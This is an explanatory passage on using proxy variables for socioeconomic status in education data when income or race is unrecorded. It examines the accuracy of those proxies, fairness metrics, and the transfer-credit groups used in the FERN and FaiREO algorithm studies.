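# Proxy variables for socioeconomic status in education data that lack protected attributes

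## What socioeconomic status is and why education records lack it

Socioeconomic status (SES) is a family's position in society, based on income, wealth, education and occupation. In the United States, dropping out is much more common among low-SES students than among their middle- and high-SES peers, and a much smaller share of them earn a bachelor's degree, according to the federal education statistics agency, NCES (2016). Schools, colleges and researchers therefore want to compare students by SES. Some also want to check whether software treats poorer students fairly. One example is an early warning system, which predicts which students may fail or leave so that staff can offer help. Both tasks require data on each student's SES, but many education datasets have only partial information or none.

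Analysts then use a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for an unrecorded one. Examples include free-meal entitlement, student grants, postcodes, and credits transferred from another college. A proxy group is the set of students whom a proxy places in one category, such as "low-income". The missing variable is usually a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic for which analysts check for unfair treatment. Race and sex usually have legal protection as well, while SES often has none, but the methods for checking are the same.

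### The components of SES

The traditional definition of SES combines family income, parental education and parental occupation. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Measuring Socioeconomic Status* (2023) gives both this definition and a broader one from a 2012 expert panel, which defines SES as access to financial, social, cultural and human capital resources. The broader definition helps to explain why SES affects study. Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues describe several ways it does so in *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions*. A student with little money may have to work long hours and live far from campus, which leaves less time for study. A student without the right connections may not know whom to ask for help, and one whose family never attended university may not know its unwritten rules.

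Descriptions of socioeconomic status often treat wealth as part of income. NCES lists them as one item, "family income/wealth", though they can differ widely. Two families with the same salary are in different positions if one owns a house and the other has debts. In *Measuring Student Socioeconomic Status*, Cookson (2020) criticizes free-meal records for this, since they are based on income alone and don't record a family's costs or assets.

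No single record covers all of this, so the panel advised combining several. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's national test of school pupils, must by law report results by SES, and for years it relied mainly on whether a pupil qualified for free or reduced-price meals. *Proposal for a NAEP SES Index* (Broer, Bai and Shipan, 2023) combines four items: the number of books in the home, the pupil's own meal eligibility, the share of pupils eligible at the school, and the higher of the two parents' education levels. Test scores correlated more strongly with this index than with meal eligibility alone. EdTrust's *Why Are Latino Students From Low-Income Backgrounds Outperforming Their More Affluent Peers?* reports that NCES has since introduced a similar combined index. The proposed index still relies on proxies, with no direct measure of income, wealth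 or occupation.

### Low income, minority status and first-generation status

A first-generation student is one whose parents lack a college degree, under one of several competing definitions. Such students are more likely than others to be poor and to belong to a racial minority. The three conditions overlap only partly, so treating them as one would lose information, and how much depends on the size of the overlap.

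Kim, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *First-generation status in context, part two*, studied 1,188,251 US applicants who used the Common App, a shared college application form, in the 2022 season. By the usual definition (no parent with a bachelor's degree), 442,932 of them were first-generation. About 60% of these applicants qualified for an application fee waiver, the study's indicator of low income, compared with about 15% of the others. By this measure, many first-generation applicants were not low-income, and many low-income applicants had a parent with a degree. First-generation status also overlaps only partly with race. Applicants from underrepresented minorities (Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander) made up 29% of all applicants and between 45% and 58% of first-generation applicants, depending on how first-generation is defined.

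First-generation students also differ in financial need. Georgetown University, summarising Common App research, reports that a little under a third of applicants whose parents each held a two-year associate degree qualified for the fee waiver, compared with more than 80% of applicants whose only parent had never attended college. Many definitions count both groups as first-generation.

Cookson counts race and ethnicity as part of SES, while the traditional definition leaves them out. Leaving race out is useful because researchers can measure how SES relates to race only if the two are separate. Broer and colleagues, whose index excluded race, found that it accounted for more of the score gap between White pupils and Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils than meal eligibility did. They also found that within each racial group, pupils with a higher index had higher average scores.

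### Why the attribute is missing

Some education records lack socioeconomic status because nobody collected it. The College Board's *2025 SAT Suite of Assessments Annual Report* (2025) covers two million students who took the SAT, the US college admission test. It reports scores by family income, but it assigns each student the median income of their census tract, a small statistical area, because it has no data on their own family's income. For 29% of students, even the tract median is unknown. Until recently, US colleges also had little reason to assemble such figures for the federal government. A new federal admissions survey, which opened on 18 December 2025, requires selective four-year colleges to break down their applications, admissions and enrolment by family income range, parental education and eligibility for the Pell Grant, the federal grant for undergraduates with financial need,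 according to the Association for Institutional Research. NACAC (2026), the association of college admission counsellors, says the survey covers about 2,200 institutions and seven academic years, most of them already past. In the Association for Institutional Research's *Feedback to the Proposed Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS)*, college data staff had already worried about reconstructing old data that they had never reported, and about "inconsistent reporting of income or first-generation status".

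In other cases the record exists but the analyst cannot get it. School meal offices and college financial-aid offices hold family incomes, but confidentiality rules limit who else may see a named student's file. The law restricts some attributes more than others. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that the European Union's data protection regulation restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and union membership. Family income is not on that list, so these restrictions explain missing race data in Europe better than they explain missing SES data.

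Data owners also remove attributes or make them less precise before they share a file. A combination of age, home district and parental occupation can identify one student, and Cohausz and colleagues note that this makes datasets with demographic fields hard to obtain and share. A common safeguard is k-anonymity, which requires that every combination of identifying traits in the file belong to at least *k* people. Owners meet this requirement by merging categories, such as replacing exact incomes with broad bands, which makes the data safer to share but less useful.

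Finally, students leave the question blank. In the 2021–22 academic year, a little more than one in five students at California's community colleges had not reported their parents' education, compared with one in ten at the California State University and about 3% at the University of California (CalMatters, 2023, published in The Press Democrat as *Who is a first-generation college student?*). Some students do not know the answer, some decline to give it, and sometimes the college fails to collect it.

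Missing answers are not random, so deleting them can bias an analysis. In the SAT class of 2025, 458,545 of 2,004,965 students (23%) gave no answer on parental education. Their mean score was 943, compared with 1029 for the whole class and 948 for students whose parents had stopped at a high-school diploma. Deleting these students raises the class average to about 1054 and removes a group that scores much like the children of less educated parents. Deleting the 8% who left race blank would instead lower the average, because their mean score was 1055. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) observes that fairness studies nevertheless often delete incomplete rows and report results as if those rows had never existed.

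*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) surveyed the datasets that fairness researchers use most and found that SES descriptors were more commonly available than some other attributes, but that researchers frequently neglected them. A dataset may therefore be worth checking for these descriptors before an analyst concludes that it lacks them.

### Counting a proxy's mistakes

When an analyst knows both the proxy and the true attribute, every student falls into one of four cells. In this example from the Common App figures, first-generation status is the proxy, and fee-waiver eligibility stands for true low income, though it is only an approximation. The counts below are also approximate because they are based on the rounded rates of 60% and 15%.

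| | Truly low-income | Not low-income |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy label: low-income** | Correctly labelled: 266,000 | Wrongly labelled: 177,000 |
| **Proxy label: not low-income** | Missed: 112,000 | Correctly left out: 634,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly low-income students whom the proxy labels low-income. In the left-hand column, that is 266,000 out of 378,000, or about 70%. Precision is the share of students labelled low-income who truly are. In the top row, that is 266,000 out of 443,000, or about 60%.

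Either number alone can mislead. A proxy that labels every applicant low-income has a sensitivity of 100% and, here, a precision of 32%. Precision also depends on the share of students who are low-income, so a figure from one institution does not carry over to another with a different share. At a college where only 10% of students are low-income, if the proxy catches and mislabels students at the same rates as above, it correctly labels about 70 of every 1,000 students as low-income and wrongly labels about 197, so precision falls to roughly 26%.

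### Two measures of fairness

The first fairness measure is the difference in selection rates. If a tutoring programme accepts 30% of low-income applicants and 45% of the rest, the difference is 15 percentage points. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, is met when this difference is zero, regardless of who needed tutoring or would have gained from it.

The second is the difference in error rates, which takes account of students' actual outcomes. For an early warning system, the miss rate is the share of failing students it did not flag, and the wrong-flag rate is the share of passing students it did flag. An analyst calculates each rate for each group and subtracts one group's rate from another's. Equal opportunity requires that people who qualify for a good outcome have the same chance of getting it in every group, so it concerns only one of the two errors. Equalized odds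 requires both error rates to be the same across groups.

The meaning of "false positive" and "false negative" depends on what a study predicts. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which examined 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, uses "positive" to mean predicted success, so a false positive is a struggling student who is left off advisers' lists. In a study that predicts failure, a false positive is a student wrongly predicted to fail.

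The two measures can give different results even when every prediction is correct. Suppose 40% of low-income students and 20% of others will leave, and a system flags exactly those students. Its error rates are zero in both groups, but its selection rates differ by 20 percentage points. McConvey and colleagues cite the general result that when groups succeed at different rates, no method can satisfy statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration (predicted probabilities that match actual frequencies) all at once.

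### What a proxy is for, and how accurate it must be

People use SES proxies to describe populations, audit algorithms for unfairness, and make decisions about individuals. A proxy that is good enough for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

Description is the use least affected by errors in the proxy. In the Common App example, the proxy puts 37% of applicants in the low-income group, when the true share is about 32%. It mislabels 289,000 people, but most of the mistakes cancel because 177,000 are wrongly included and 112,000 are wrongly excluded. An analyst can get an accurate headcount if the two kinds of mistake balance, or if their size is known and the total can be corrected. Comparing years or colleges also requires the size of the error to stay steady, or a change in the error will look like a change in the students.

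An audit needs a proxy that reveals gaps in selection rates between low-income and other applicants, and sensitivity and precision do not measure this. Suppose 200 students apply to a college. The proxy labels 100 of them low-income, of whom 60 actually are, and 15 of the other 100 are also low-income. The college admits 50 from each group of 100, so the audit finds no gap. But if those admitted include only 20 of the 60 low-income students in the first group and 5 of the 15 in the second, the college has admitted 25 of 75 low-income applicants (33%) and 75 of 125 others (60%), a gap of 27 percentage points.

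It did so because the better-off students whom the proxy mislabelled as low-income were unusually likely to be admitted, which raised the apparent admission rate for low-income students. This is outcome-related error, meaning mislabelling that is more common among students with good outcomes or among those with bad ones. If the same number of errors had been random, the audit would still have shown a gap, 44% against 56%, though a smaller one than the true gap. Wang and colleagues warn that a weak proxy can lead an analyst to overestimate bias as well as to underestimate it. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample that equal selection rates across the assigned groups do not guarantee equal rates across the true ones, even if an analyst assigns each person to the most probable group given everything else on record. Earlier work had found conditions under which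 a proxy audit can be trusted, but according to the paper they are often too strong to hold in practice.

Wrong labels matter most in decisions about individual students, because one student's error does not offset another's. McConvey and colleagues illustrate the harm with two composite students based on fieldwork at the Ontario college. One is nineteen and the first in her family to attend college. The system flags her largely because of her postal code, funding source and first-generation status. She is managing well but takes up one of the adviser's few appointments, and she reads the flag as a judgement that she does not belong. The other is an international student struggling with coursework in his third language. Because past international students did well, the system scores him as likely to succeed, and the adviser hears of him only when he fails to register for the next term.

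Which error matters more depends on how the label is used. If a college has forty bursaries for low-income students, precision matters more, because each bursary given to a wrongly labelled student is one that a low-income student doesn't get. If it is emailing students about fee waivers, sensitivity matters more, because an email sent to the wrong student does almost no harm. The trait itself may also need to change with the purpose. Kim and colleagues suggest that a programme guiding pupils through college application deadlines could reasonably ask whether the adults now caring for them attended a US college. A programme offering career contacts to students near graduation might ask whether their parents held a degree, from any country, before the student was born.

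## Building student groups from transfer credits and entry route

Two studies from a computer science group at the University of Minnesota built a proxy for socioeconomic status from ordinary enrolment records. Both tested algorithms designed to treat groups of students fairly. *FERN* (Kalantzi, Polyzou and Karypis, 2020) formed student teams whose members could learn from one another. *FaiREO* (Polyzou, Kalantzi and Karypis, 2021) adjusted a course recommendation system so that each group received its share of every course's recommendations.

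Both algorithms required students to be divided into protected groups, but neither dataset contained a protected attribute. The researchers therefore used two fields that the university recorded, entry route (whether a student came straight from high school or from another college) and number of transferred credits, "to simulate the socioeconomic status of the students". They wanted to test algorithms on realistic groups and did not claim to have measured anyone's income. They did not check the groups against income or race in either study.

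### From two fields to three groups

Students who came from another college formed one group, NAS, however many credits they brought. Those who came straight from high school were split by their transfer credits. The "AP" in HSAP stands for Advanced Placement, a programme of US high-school courses with exams for which many universities grant credit.

| Group | Entry route | Transfer credits | Label in FaiREO |
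|---|---|---|---|
| HS | High school | Less than 15 | "Minorities, low-income" |
| HSAP | High school | More than 15 | "High-income" |
| NAS | Another college | Any number | "Low-income" |

The labels in the last column appear in FaiREO under the heading "Common Student Characteristics". FERN has the same three groups without these labels, as does Polyzou's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Models and Algorithms for Performance Prediction and Course Recommendation in Higher Education*, which contains an earlier version of the FaiREO work.

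HS and HSAP are used as proxies because minority and low-income students are underrepresented in AP classes, and only a small percentage of them take and pass the exams. A student who arrives with few credits is therefore more likely to be from a minority or a low-income family than one who arrives with many. But most students in the HS group could still be neither. Suppose 200 students enter from high school and 40 of them are low-income. Of those 40, 30 have fewer than 15 credits and are placed in HS, along with 80 of the other 160. Low-income students then make up 30 of the 110 students in HS (27%) and 10 of the 90 in HSAP (11%). They are more than twice as common in HS, but labeling the whole HS group "low-income" would be wrong for nearly three-quarters of its students.

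The AP argument also applies to only some of the credits. Polyzou notes that students commonly transfer credits from other institutions or from qualifying courses they took in high school. Students who earn enough credits through dual enrolment, which means taking college courses for credit while in high school, fall into HSAP even if they never sat an AP exam.

The authors did not know which college each NAS student had come from. They relied on reports that almost half of transfer students come from two-year colleges, which are a major route into four-year universities for minority and low-income students. That means more than half come from elsewhere. Neither study spells out the abbreviation, but in the admissions policy of the University of Minnesota's Crookston campus, NAS stands for "New Advanced Standing" and includes students who transfer from another campus of the university. If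 the studies' data used the same definition, a student who moved between two Minnesota campuses would count as "low-income" in FaiREO.

The label "Minorities, low-income" also merges race and income, which overlap only partly. When several protected attributes are available, Polyzou and colleagues recommend a separate group for each combination of values, which would separate low-income White students from low-income Black students, for example. Transfer credits cannot distinguish these groups. The labels also don't match the reasoning, since the argument for NAS is partly about minority students but its label refers only to income.

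The cut-off of 15 credits, roughly one semester of full-time study in the United States, is another weak point. Neither study explains the choice or reports results for a different number. Students with 14 and 16 credits may differ by less than a single course, yet FaiREO labels one group low-income and the other high-income. A student with exactly 15 credits belongs to neither group, because the definitions are "less than 15" and "more than 15". FERN's three groups add up to the full number of students in each department, so either no student had exactly 15 credits or the paper does not describe how those students were handled. An analyst who reuses this proxy can include them by changing "more than 15" to "15 or more", and can repeat the analysis with cut-offs such as 10 and 20 to see whether the results change.

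### Group sizes and the students left out

Group sizes differ greatly between the studies. The FaiREO counts below are approximate because the study reports each group only as a rounded share.

| Dataset | Students | HS | HSAP | NAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERN, mathematics | 355 | 102 (29%) | 140 (39%) | 113 (32%) |
| FERN, computer science | 400 | 57 (14%) | 215 (54%) | 128 (32%) |
| FERN, mechanical engineering | 400 | 61 (15%) | 220 (55%) | 119 (30%) |
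| FaiREO, fall 2014 | 188 | 36 (19%) | 143 (76%) | 11 (6%) |
| FaiREO, spring 2015 | 170 | 31 (18%) | 129 (76%) | 9 (5%) |
| FaiREO, fall 2015 | 112 | 24 (21%) | 82 (73%) | 7 (6%) |

NAS students made up 32% of FERN's computer science students but only 5–6% of FaiREO's, all of whom were in computer science. FERN identifies its source only as a large public university. If both studies used Minnesota records, as seems likely, their selection rules may explain much of the difference. FaiREO kept only full-time students who graduated with a bachelor's degree, which would reduce the share of NAS students if transfer students more often study part-time or leave without a degree. FERN did not require graduation. It kept students who had earned a grade from A to D in each of the six most frequently taken courses in their major, and then took the 400 most recent in the two larger departments.

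Both rules remove students who left early, and low-SES students are overrepresented among them. The low-income students who remain may resemble their classmates more closely than the ones who left did. A working recommendation system also could not use FaiREO's rule, because it has to advise students before anyone knows whether they will graduate.

### FaiREO: equal shares of course recommendations

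FaiREO starts with an existing system that scores how well each course suits each student. Without adjustment, that system recommends each student's five highest-scoring courses. Polyzou and colleagues treat a recommendation as an opportunity, because it may lead a student to consider a course they would otherwise have overlooked. In their experiments, recommendations for a course are fair when each group receives them in proportion to its share of the students. If HS students make up 19% of the student population, they should receive 19% of the recommendations for every course.

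The first objective measures how far the recommendations depart from these shares. For a group *p*, the share of unfair recommendations is:

*o*ₚ = Σⱼ |*r*ₚⱼ − *x*ₚ*r*ⱼ| / (*n*ₚ*k*)

Here *r*ⱼ is the number of students to whom the system recommends course *j*, and *r*ₚⱼ is the number of those students in group *p*. The group's fair share is *x*ₚ, its size is *n*ₚ, and *k* is the number of courses recommended to each student (five). The formula sums the mismatches over all courses and divides by the total number of recommendations the group receives.

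In fall 2014, the roughly 36 HS students received about 180 recommendations in total. Suppose the system recommended a course to 50 students, only 4 of them in HS. The fair number would be 19% of 50, or 9.5, so the mismatch is 5.5. That course adds about 3 percentage points to the HS group's unfair share.

Recommending the same five courses to everyone would make *o*ₚ zero for all groups, but those courses would suit many students badly. The second objective guards against this by measuring the loss of quality:

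*q*ₚ = (*Y*ₚ − *Y*′ₚ) / *Y*ₚ

*Y*ₚ is the total score of the courses first recommended to the group, and *Y*′ₚ is the total after the adjustment. The algorithm then minimizes a weighted sum of the two objectives:

*V* = *aO* + (1 − *a*)*Q*

*O* is the largest *o*ₚ of any group, *Q* is the largest *q*ₚ, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much equal shares matter relative to quality. The algorithm starts with the original recommendations and replaces one course in one student's list at a time, choosing the replacement that lowers *V* the most. It stops when no single replacement lowers *V*. One version, GHC-Tabu, can also make up to 150 replacements that raise *V*, since these may lead to a better solution later.

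Before adjustment, the share of unfair recommendations for the worst-affected group was 16.5% in fall 2014, 14.9% in spring 2015 and 22.1% in fall 2015. The algorithms reduced it to 2% or less in all three semesters, with a quality loss below 10%. Even with *a* set to only 0.1, GHC-Tabu cut the fall 2014 figure to 9.2%. Other tests used artificial data with two or four groups. In the hardest of those datasets, about 45% of recommendations were unfair for the worst-affected group, and the algorithms eliminated the unfairness with a quality loss of about 10%. These results, which do not depend on whether the HS students were poor, support the claim that the algorithms can balance recommendations across whatever groups an analyst supplies.

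"Quality" here is measured by scores from Scholars Walk, a recommender that Polyzou and others had developed earlier. It uses the courses a student took last semester to find the courses that earlier students tended to take next. In Polyzou's tests across 23 majors, its lists contained about 47% of the courses that students went on to take. A 10% loss of quality is therefore a 10% fall in scores based on past enrolment patterns, and its effect on grades or graduation is unknown.

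#### Small groups and the worst score

Because *O* is the largest *o*ₚ, a single group determines it. This rule is meant to limit the worst outcome for any protected group, which is reasonable when the groups are real and the labels are accurate. In these data, the worst-scoring group is always HS or NAS. For any course, the number of recommendations that some groups receive above their fair share equals the number that other groups lack, so the HSAP mismatch cannot exceed the HS and NAS mismatches combined. FaiREO then divides the HSAP mismatch by about 715 recommendations in fall 2014, compared with 180 for HS and 55 for NAS. The HSAP score is therefore always below 40% of the higher of the other two scores.

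The percentages can therefore represent very few recommendations. The 16.5% in fall 2014 is about 30 recommendations if HS was the worst-affected group, and about 9 if it was NAS. GHC-Tabu eventually brought every group in that semester to 1.3% or less, which for NAS is less than one recommendation. NAS has only 7 to 11 students, so one wrongly labelled student makes up 9% to 14% of the group and can noticeably change its score.

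GHC-Tabu also looks for improvements by changing only the lists of the group with the highest *o*ₚ, and moves to another group only if it finds none there. It therefore starts with HS or NAS students, who are the first to lose courses that the recommender had ranked higher for them. If the proxy has put a well-off student in one of these groups, that student's list can be changed in the same way.

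Polyzou's dissertation also combines the scores of all the groups by taking the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm). In spring 2015, this measure fell from 0.172 to 0.094 with *a* at 0.2, and the quality loss stayed below 0.0075. Every group contributes to the measure, but a group of 9 students still has as much weight as a group of 129. An analyst with groups this small could pool several semesters before measuring fairness.

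#### Credits also affect which courses come next

Transfer credits also affect which courses a student needs, which makes them a problematic proxy for socioeconomic status in a study of course recommendations. Students who arrive with many credits have often covered introductory material already, and transfer students may have completed part of their degree elsewhere. Scholars Walk bases its suggestions on recent courses, and FaiREO gives a score of zero to any course a student has already taken. Recommendations would therefore differ between HS, HSAP and NAS even if the three groups had identical family incomes.

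Some of the unfairness that FaiREO measured may reflect these different stages of study. Removing that part could mean recommending an introductory course to students who do not need it, although the quality objective discourages this. FaiREO lets a department set a different fair share for each course, but the experiments used each group's share of all students, which the paper describes as a starting point when nothing better is known. Comparing students at the same stage of their degree would help to separate the two explanations.

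### FERN: equal benefit from teammates

FERN applies the same three groups to teamwork. It represents each student's skills by their grades in selected courses, and counts a student as benefiting from a teammate who has a higher grade in at least one of them. In the experiments any difference counted, however small. A student's individual benefit is the share of their teammates from whom they benefit:

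individual benefit = teammates the student can learn from / all the student's teammates

A group's benefit is the average of its members' benefits. If HS students can learn from 60% of their teammates on average and HSAP students from 80%, the teams are unfair to HS students. The algorithm searches for teams that have enough combined skill for the task, give students a high average benefit, and keep the variance between the groups' benefits low. Kalantzi and colleagues published a journal version of the study in December 2022.

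This definition puts high achievers at a disadvantage, because a student with top grades has few people to learn from. Grades therefore determine which group needs help, and in *FERN* they don't follow the order that FaiREO's income labels would suggest. NAS, which FaiREO labels "Low-income", had the strongest results in mathematics, with 50% of students averaging a grade in the A range over two courses, compared with 41% of HSAP students and 29% of HS students. When mathematics teams were formed randomly, the variance between the groups' benefits was 30.8, a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points.

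In mechanical engineering, the groups had very similar grades. About 90% of the 61 HS students averaged an A or a B, as did 89% of the 119 NAS students and 90% of the 220 HSAP students. The shares with an A average differed somewhat more, at 31%, 36% and 40%. Random teams benefited the groups almost equally, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so the algorithm had little unfairness to remove. The similar grades might mean that the proxy fails to separate students by SES, or that SES makes little difference to grades among students who complete six core courses. Telling these explanations apart would require income data, which the study lacks.

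FERN reduced the variance between groups to 0.02 in mathematics and to 0.00 in the other two departments. It also raised the average individual benefit in mechanical engineering from 64% with random teams to 99.75%. With an average that high, the groups can differ very little. Even if the whole shortfall of 0.25% fell on the 61 HS students, their benefit would still be above 98%. The same teams would therefore look almost equally fair if the 400 students were divided at random into groups of these sizes. Similarly, FERN's method for forming initial teams ignores the groups, yet in computer science it left a variance of only 0.01, compared with 4.16 for random teams.

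## Checking whether transfer and enrolment records indicate low income

The Minnesota groups are based on the assumptions that low-income and minority students bring fewer AP credits to university and that transfer students tend to be poorer than those who come straight from high school. Other sources give both assumptions some support as statements about averages, but the gaps are modest and some have narrowed since the studies' data were recorded. Analysts may also treat part-time enrolment as a sign of low income.

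### AP exams by income and race

In 2026, 877,703 US students with financial need took AP exams, up from 557,434 in 2016, according to College Board's *Funding for AP Students with Financial Need*. They made up 27% of US exam takers in 2026. "Financial need" here means qualifying for a reduced exam fee. *More Low-Income Students Taking AP Classes* (Gewertz, 2009) reports that 17% of exam takers in the high-school class of 2008 came from low-income families. The 2008 figure covers a graduating class and the 2026 figure covers a single year's exam takers, so they are not strictly comparable, but access has widened.

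Universities usually require a score of at least 3 out of 5 for AP credit, and low-income students reach it less often. Jacobs (2023), citing The New York Times, reported that 60% of low-income students scored only 1 or 2, compared with 38% of all AP takers. If those rates still held in 2026, students with financial need would make up about 17% of students with passing scores. The Jack Kent Cooke Foundation's *Under-Resourced Students Increasingly Participate in AP Courses, but Inequities Persist* reports a smaller gap, with 48% of low-income students earning at least one qualifying score, 17 points below higher-income students. Those rates would put the share at about 21%. Both estimates are rough because the pass rates are older than the 27% figure, but they support the idea that low-income students earn less AP credit.

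However, if each exam earns three or four credits, a student needs to pass four to six exams, not just one, to exceed the proxy's cut-off of 15 credits. Public high-school graduates of 2025 who took any AP exams took an average of 3.7, according to College Board's *AP Cohort Data Report*. A typical AP student could therefore pass every exam and still fall into HS, the group that FaiREO labels "Minorities, low-income". To test the proxy properly, an analyst would need the share of students at each income level who pass at least four exams.

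Some students take AP courses but not the exam, so they earn no AP credit. In Wisconsin, this was true of about 50% of Black students in AP courses, 43% of Hispanic students, 30% of White students and 25% of Asian students, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Study Finds Racial Gap in Advance Placement Tests*.

The assumption about minority students held more clearly in the past. Robelen (2010) reported in *Disadvantaged Students Continue AP Climb* that Black students were 14.5% of the class of 2009 but only 3.7% of those who passed an AP exam. The table uses the College Board's figures for the share of public high-school graduates who took at least one AP exam, whether or not they passed.

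| Graduates | US, 2015 | US, 2025 | Minnesota, 2015 | Minnesota, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 67.7% | 70.0% | 39.7% | 42.8% |
| Hispanic | 31.7% | 36.4% | 21.1% | 24.3% |
| White | 33.9% | 33.8% | 33.7% | 30.5% |
| Black | 21.9% | 24.6% | 18.0% | 21.2% |

Nationally, Hispanic graduates are now more likely than White graduates to have taken an AP exam. In Minnesota they are still less likely, but the gap halved in ten years, from 12.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Asian graduates have the highest rate both nationally and in Minnesota, so a low credit count cannot serve as a proxy for minority status in general.

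These figures are incomplete because students can decline to give their race. In Colorado, 42.2% of the class of 2025 took an AP exam, but the reported rate for each of these four groups is below 8%, which suggests that most exam takers there have no race on record. The form also changed in 2016, when students could first choose "two or more races", so part of the ten-year change may come from the new categories.

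### How a fixed rule drifts

As access to AP widens, the same cut-off begins to select different students, an example of proxy drift. Suppose 1,000 freshmen enter a university each year, 250 of them low-income. At first, 10% of the low-income students and 40% of the others bring more than 15 credits. Ten years later, the shares are 30% and 50%.

| | At first | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income students in the low-credit group | 225 of 675 (33%) | 175 of 550 (32%) |
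| Low-income students in the high-credit group | 25 of 325 (8%) | 75 of 450 (17%) |
| Sensitivity of the low-credit label | 90% | 70% |

The label now misses 30% of low-income students, up from 10%, and the two groups have become more alike. The label's precision hardly changes, so an analyst who checked only precision would miss the drift.

This can look like progress. Suppose 60% of low-income students and 80% of the others graduate in both periods, regardless of how many credits they transferred. The difference in graduation rates between the low-credit and high-credit groups falls from about 5 percentage points to 3. The university might conclude that it had reduced inequality, even though the gap between low-income students and the others is still 20 points.

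Drift can also happen without any change in the students. The College Board recently changed how it sets AP scores, and the pass rate rose by 30 percentage points in English literature, to 77.9% in 2022, and by 21 points in chemistry, to 75.1% in 2023 (The Washington Times, 2024). According to the College Board, a record 1,900 institutions now give credit for a score of 3 on at least one exam, over 600 more than in 2015. A student could therefore arrive with more credits than an equally able student from a similar family did ten years earlier.

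FaiREO's data end in fall 2015, before most of these changes. An analyst using the same groups today could replace the fixed cut-off with a relative one, such as the bottom third of each year's freshmen by number of credits. That would correct for a general rise in credits, but not for changes in who earns them.

### Credits from dual enrolment and the International Baccalaureate

Transfer credits can also come from dual enrolment or from the International Baccalaureate (IB), another high-school programme whose exams can earn university credit. All4Ed's *Minnesota Fact Sheet* (2025) describes Minnesota's two state-funded forms of dual enrolment. In Concurrent Enrollment, students take college courses at their own high school. In Postsecondary Enrollment Options (PSEO), students in grades 10 to 12 take courses at a college. Some districts also arrange "PSEO by Contract" with a local college,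 but the state's participation figures exclude these students.

Under the University of Minnesota's *High School Counselor Handbook*, high-school students with credits from AP, PSEO or College in the Schools (a concurrent enrolment programme) still apply as freshmen. A transfer student is someone who enrolled at a college after graduating from high school.

Dual enrolment is common in Minnesota. *Tracking Transfer* (Velasco, Fink and colleagues, 2024) covers undergraduates who entered US four-year colleges in 2015–16, around the time of FaiREO's data. In Minnesota, 24% of these entrants were still in high school and taking dual-enrolment courses, and another 17% had taken such courses earlier. Among entrants no longer in high school, about 22% had taken dual-enrolment courses, compared with 16% nationally.

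Washington Monthly (2021) judged that dual enrolment seemed to have a better record than AP of enrolling minority and low-income students. Even so, Velasco and colleagues say that low-income, Black and Hispanic students are underrepresented in dual enrolment nationally. According to research quoted by the advocacy group People for PSEO, economically disadvantaged students and students of colour also take part in PSEO at lower rates than White students. Having few credits of either kind is therefore some sign of disadvantage, though probably a weaker one for dual enrolment. Analysts in Minnesota can compare participation by race across the programmes in the Minnesota Department of Education's *2026 Rigorous Course Taking Report to the Legislature* (2026).

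A student's credits also depend on what the high school offers. According to the College Board, 64.2% of US public high schools offered at least one AP course in 2024–25, and 46.6% offered five or more. The shares were 41.2% and 23.8% in Minnesota, and 93.5% and 86.2% in New Jersey. These are shares of schools, so a small school counts as much as a large one. Dual enrolment was more widely available, at over 80% of US high schools in 2017–18 and 90% of rural ones, according to Washington Monthly. A well-off student whose school offers neither AP nor dual enrolment would probably be in HS, while a low-income student at a school with a large programme could be in HSAP.

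At some universities, a cut-off of 15 credits may be too low to separate students at all. The University of California's *Performance Outcome Measures* (2026) reports that students who entered as freshmen and graduated in 2024–25 had an average of 214 quarter units, including 179 earned at the university. The other 35 equal about 23 semester credits. Students may have earned some of these elsewhere after entry, and a few students with very high totals could raise the average. Even so, FaiREO's rule might label a large share of these students "high-income", though 36% of the whole group had received a Pell Grant.

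If the registrar records the source of each credit, an analyst can count AP and IB credits separately from college courses. The proxy would then at least fit the argument for using it, which is about AP.

### From community college to graduation

The argument for using transfer status as a proxy for low income is that community colleges enrol many low-income students. But most community-college students never reach a four-year university, and low-income students are less likely than students overall to transfer and earn a bachelor's degree. Velasco and colleagues found that 16% of students who started at a community college in fall 2015 had done both within six years. The rate was 11% for low-income students, 13% for Hispanic students, 9% for Black students and 6% for older students.

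The low-income share therefore falls at each stage. The table's figure for graduates is calculated from the 36% in the first row and the two completion rates.

| Students | Low-income share |
|---|---|
| Started at a community college, fall 2015 | 36% |
| Entered a four-year college from a community college, 2015–16 | 30% |
| Started at a community college in fall 2015 and earned a bachelor's degree within six years | About 25% |
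| Entered a four-year college with no earlier college study, 2015–16 | 25% |

Among students who began at a community college and went on to graduate, the low-income share is about the same as among new freshmen. The freshmen's share probably also falls by graduation, so a difference may remain among graduates, but it will be much smaller than the difference between the two kinds of college. FaiREO kept only graduates, so it applied its "low-income" label only to transfer students who had graduated.

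"Low-income" in these reports is itself a proxy, meaning that the student's home address was in a census tract in the bottom 40% by median household income. The totals used to calculate the percentages for the two groups of four-year entrants include students with no known address. Excluding those students gives low-income shares of about 34% for community-college transfers and 30% for freshmen, which narrows the gap from 5 percentage points to 4. The gap was somewhat wider at very selective colleges, where 22% of transfers and 15% of freshmen were low-income.

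Far more low-income students are also freshmen than transfers, because there are many more freshmen. The study included 396,287 community-college transfers and 1,840,251 students with no earlier college study. An analyst who labelled the transfers "low-income" would correctly label about 119,000 low-income students and miss about 460,000, a sensitivity of roughly 21%.

Completion has changed little since. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Tracking Transfer* (2026) reports that 31.6% of students who started at a community college in fall 2018 transferred within six years, and 48.7% of those who transferred completed a bachelor's degree, or about 15% of all who started. Among students who had taken dual-enrolment courses in high school, 45.4% transferred and 58.6% of those completed a bachelor's degree, or about 27% overall.

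#### Transfers between four-year colleges

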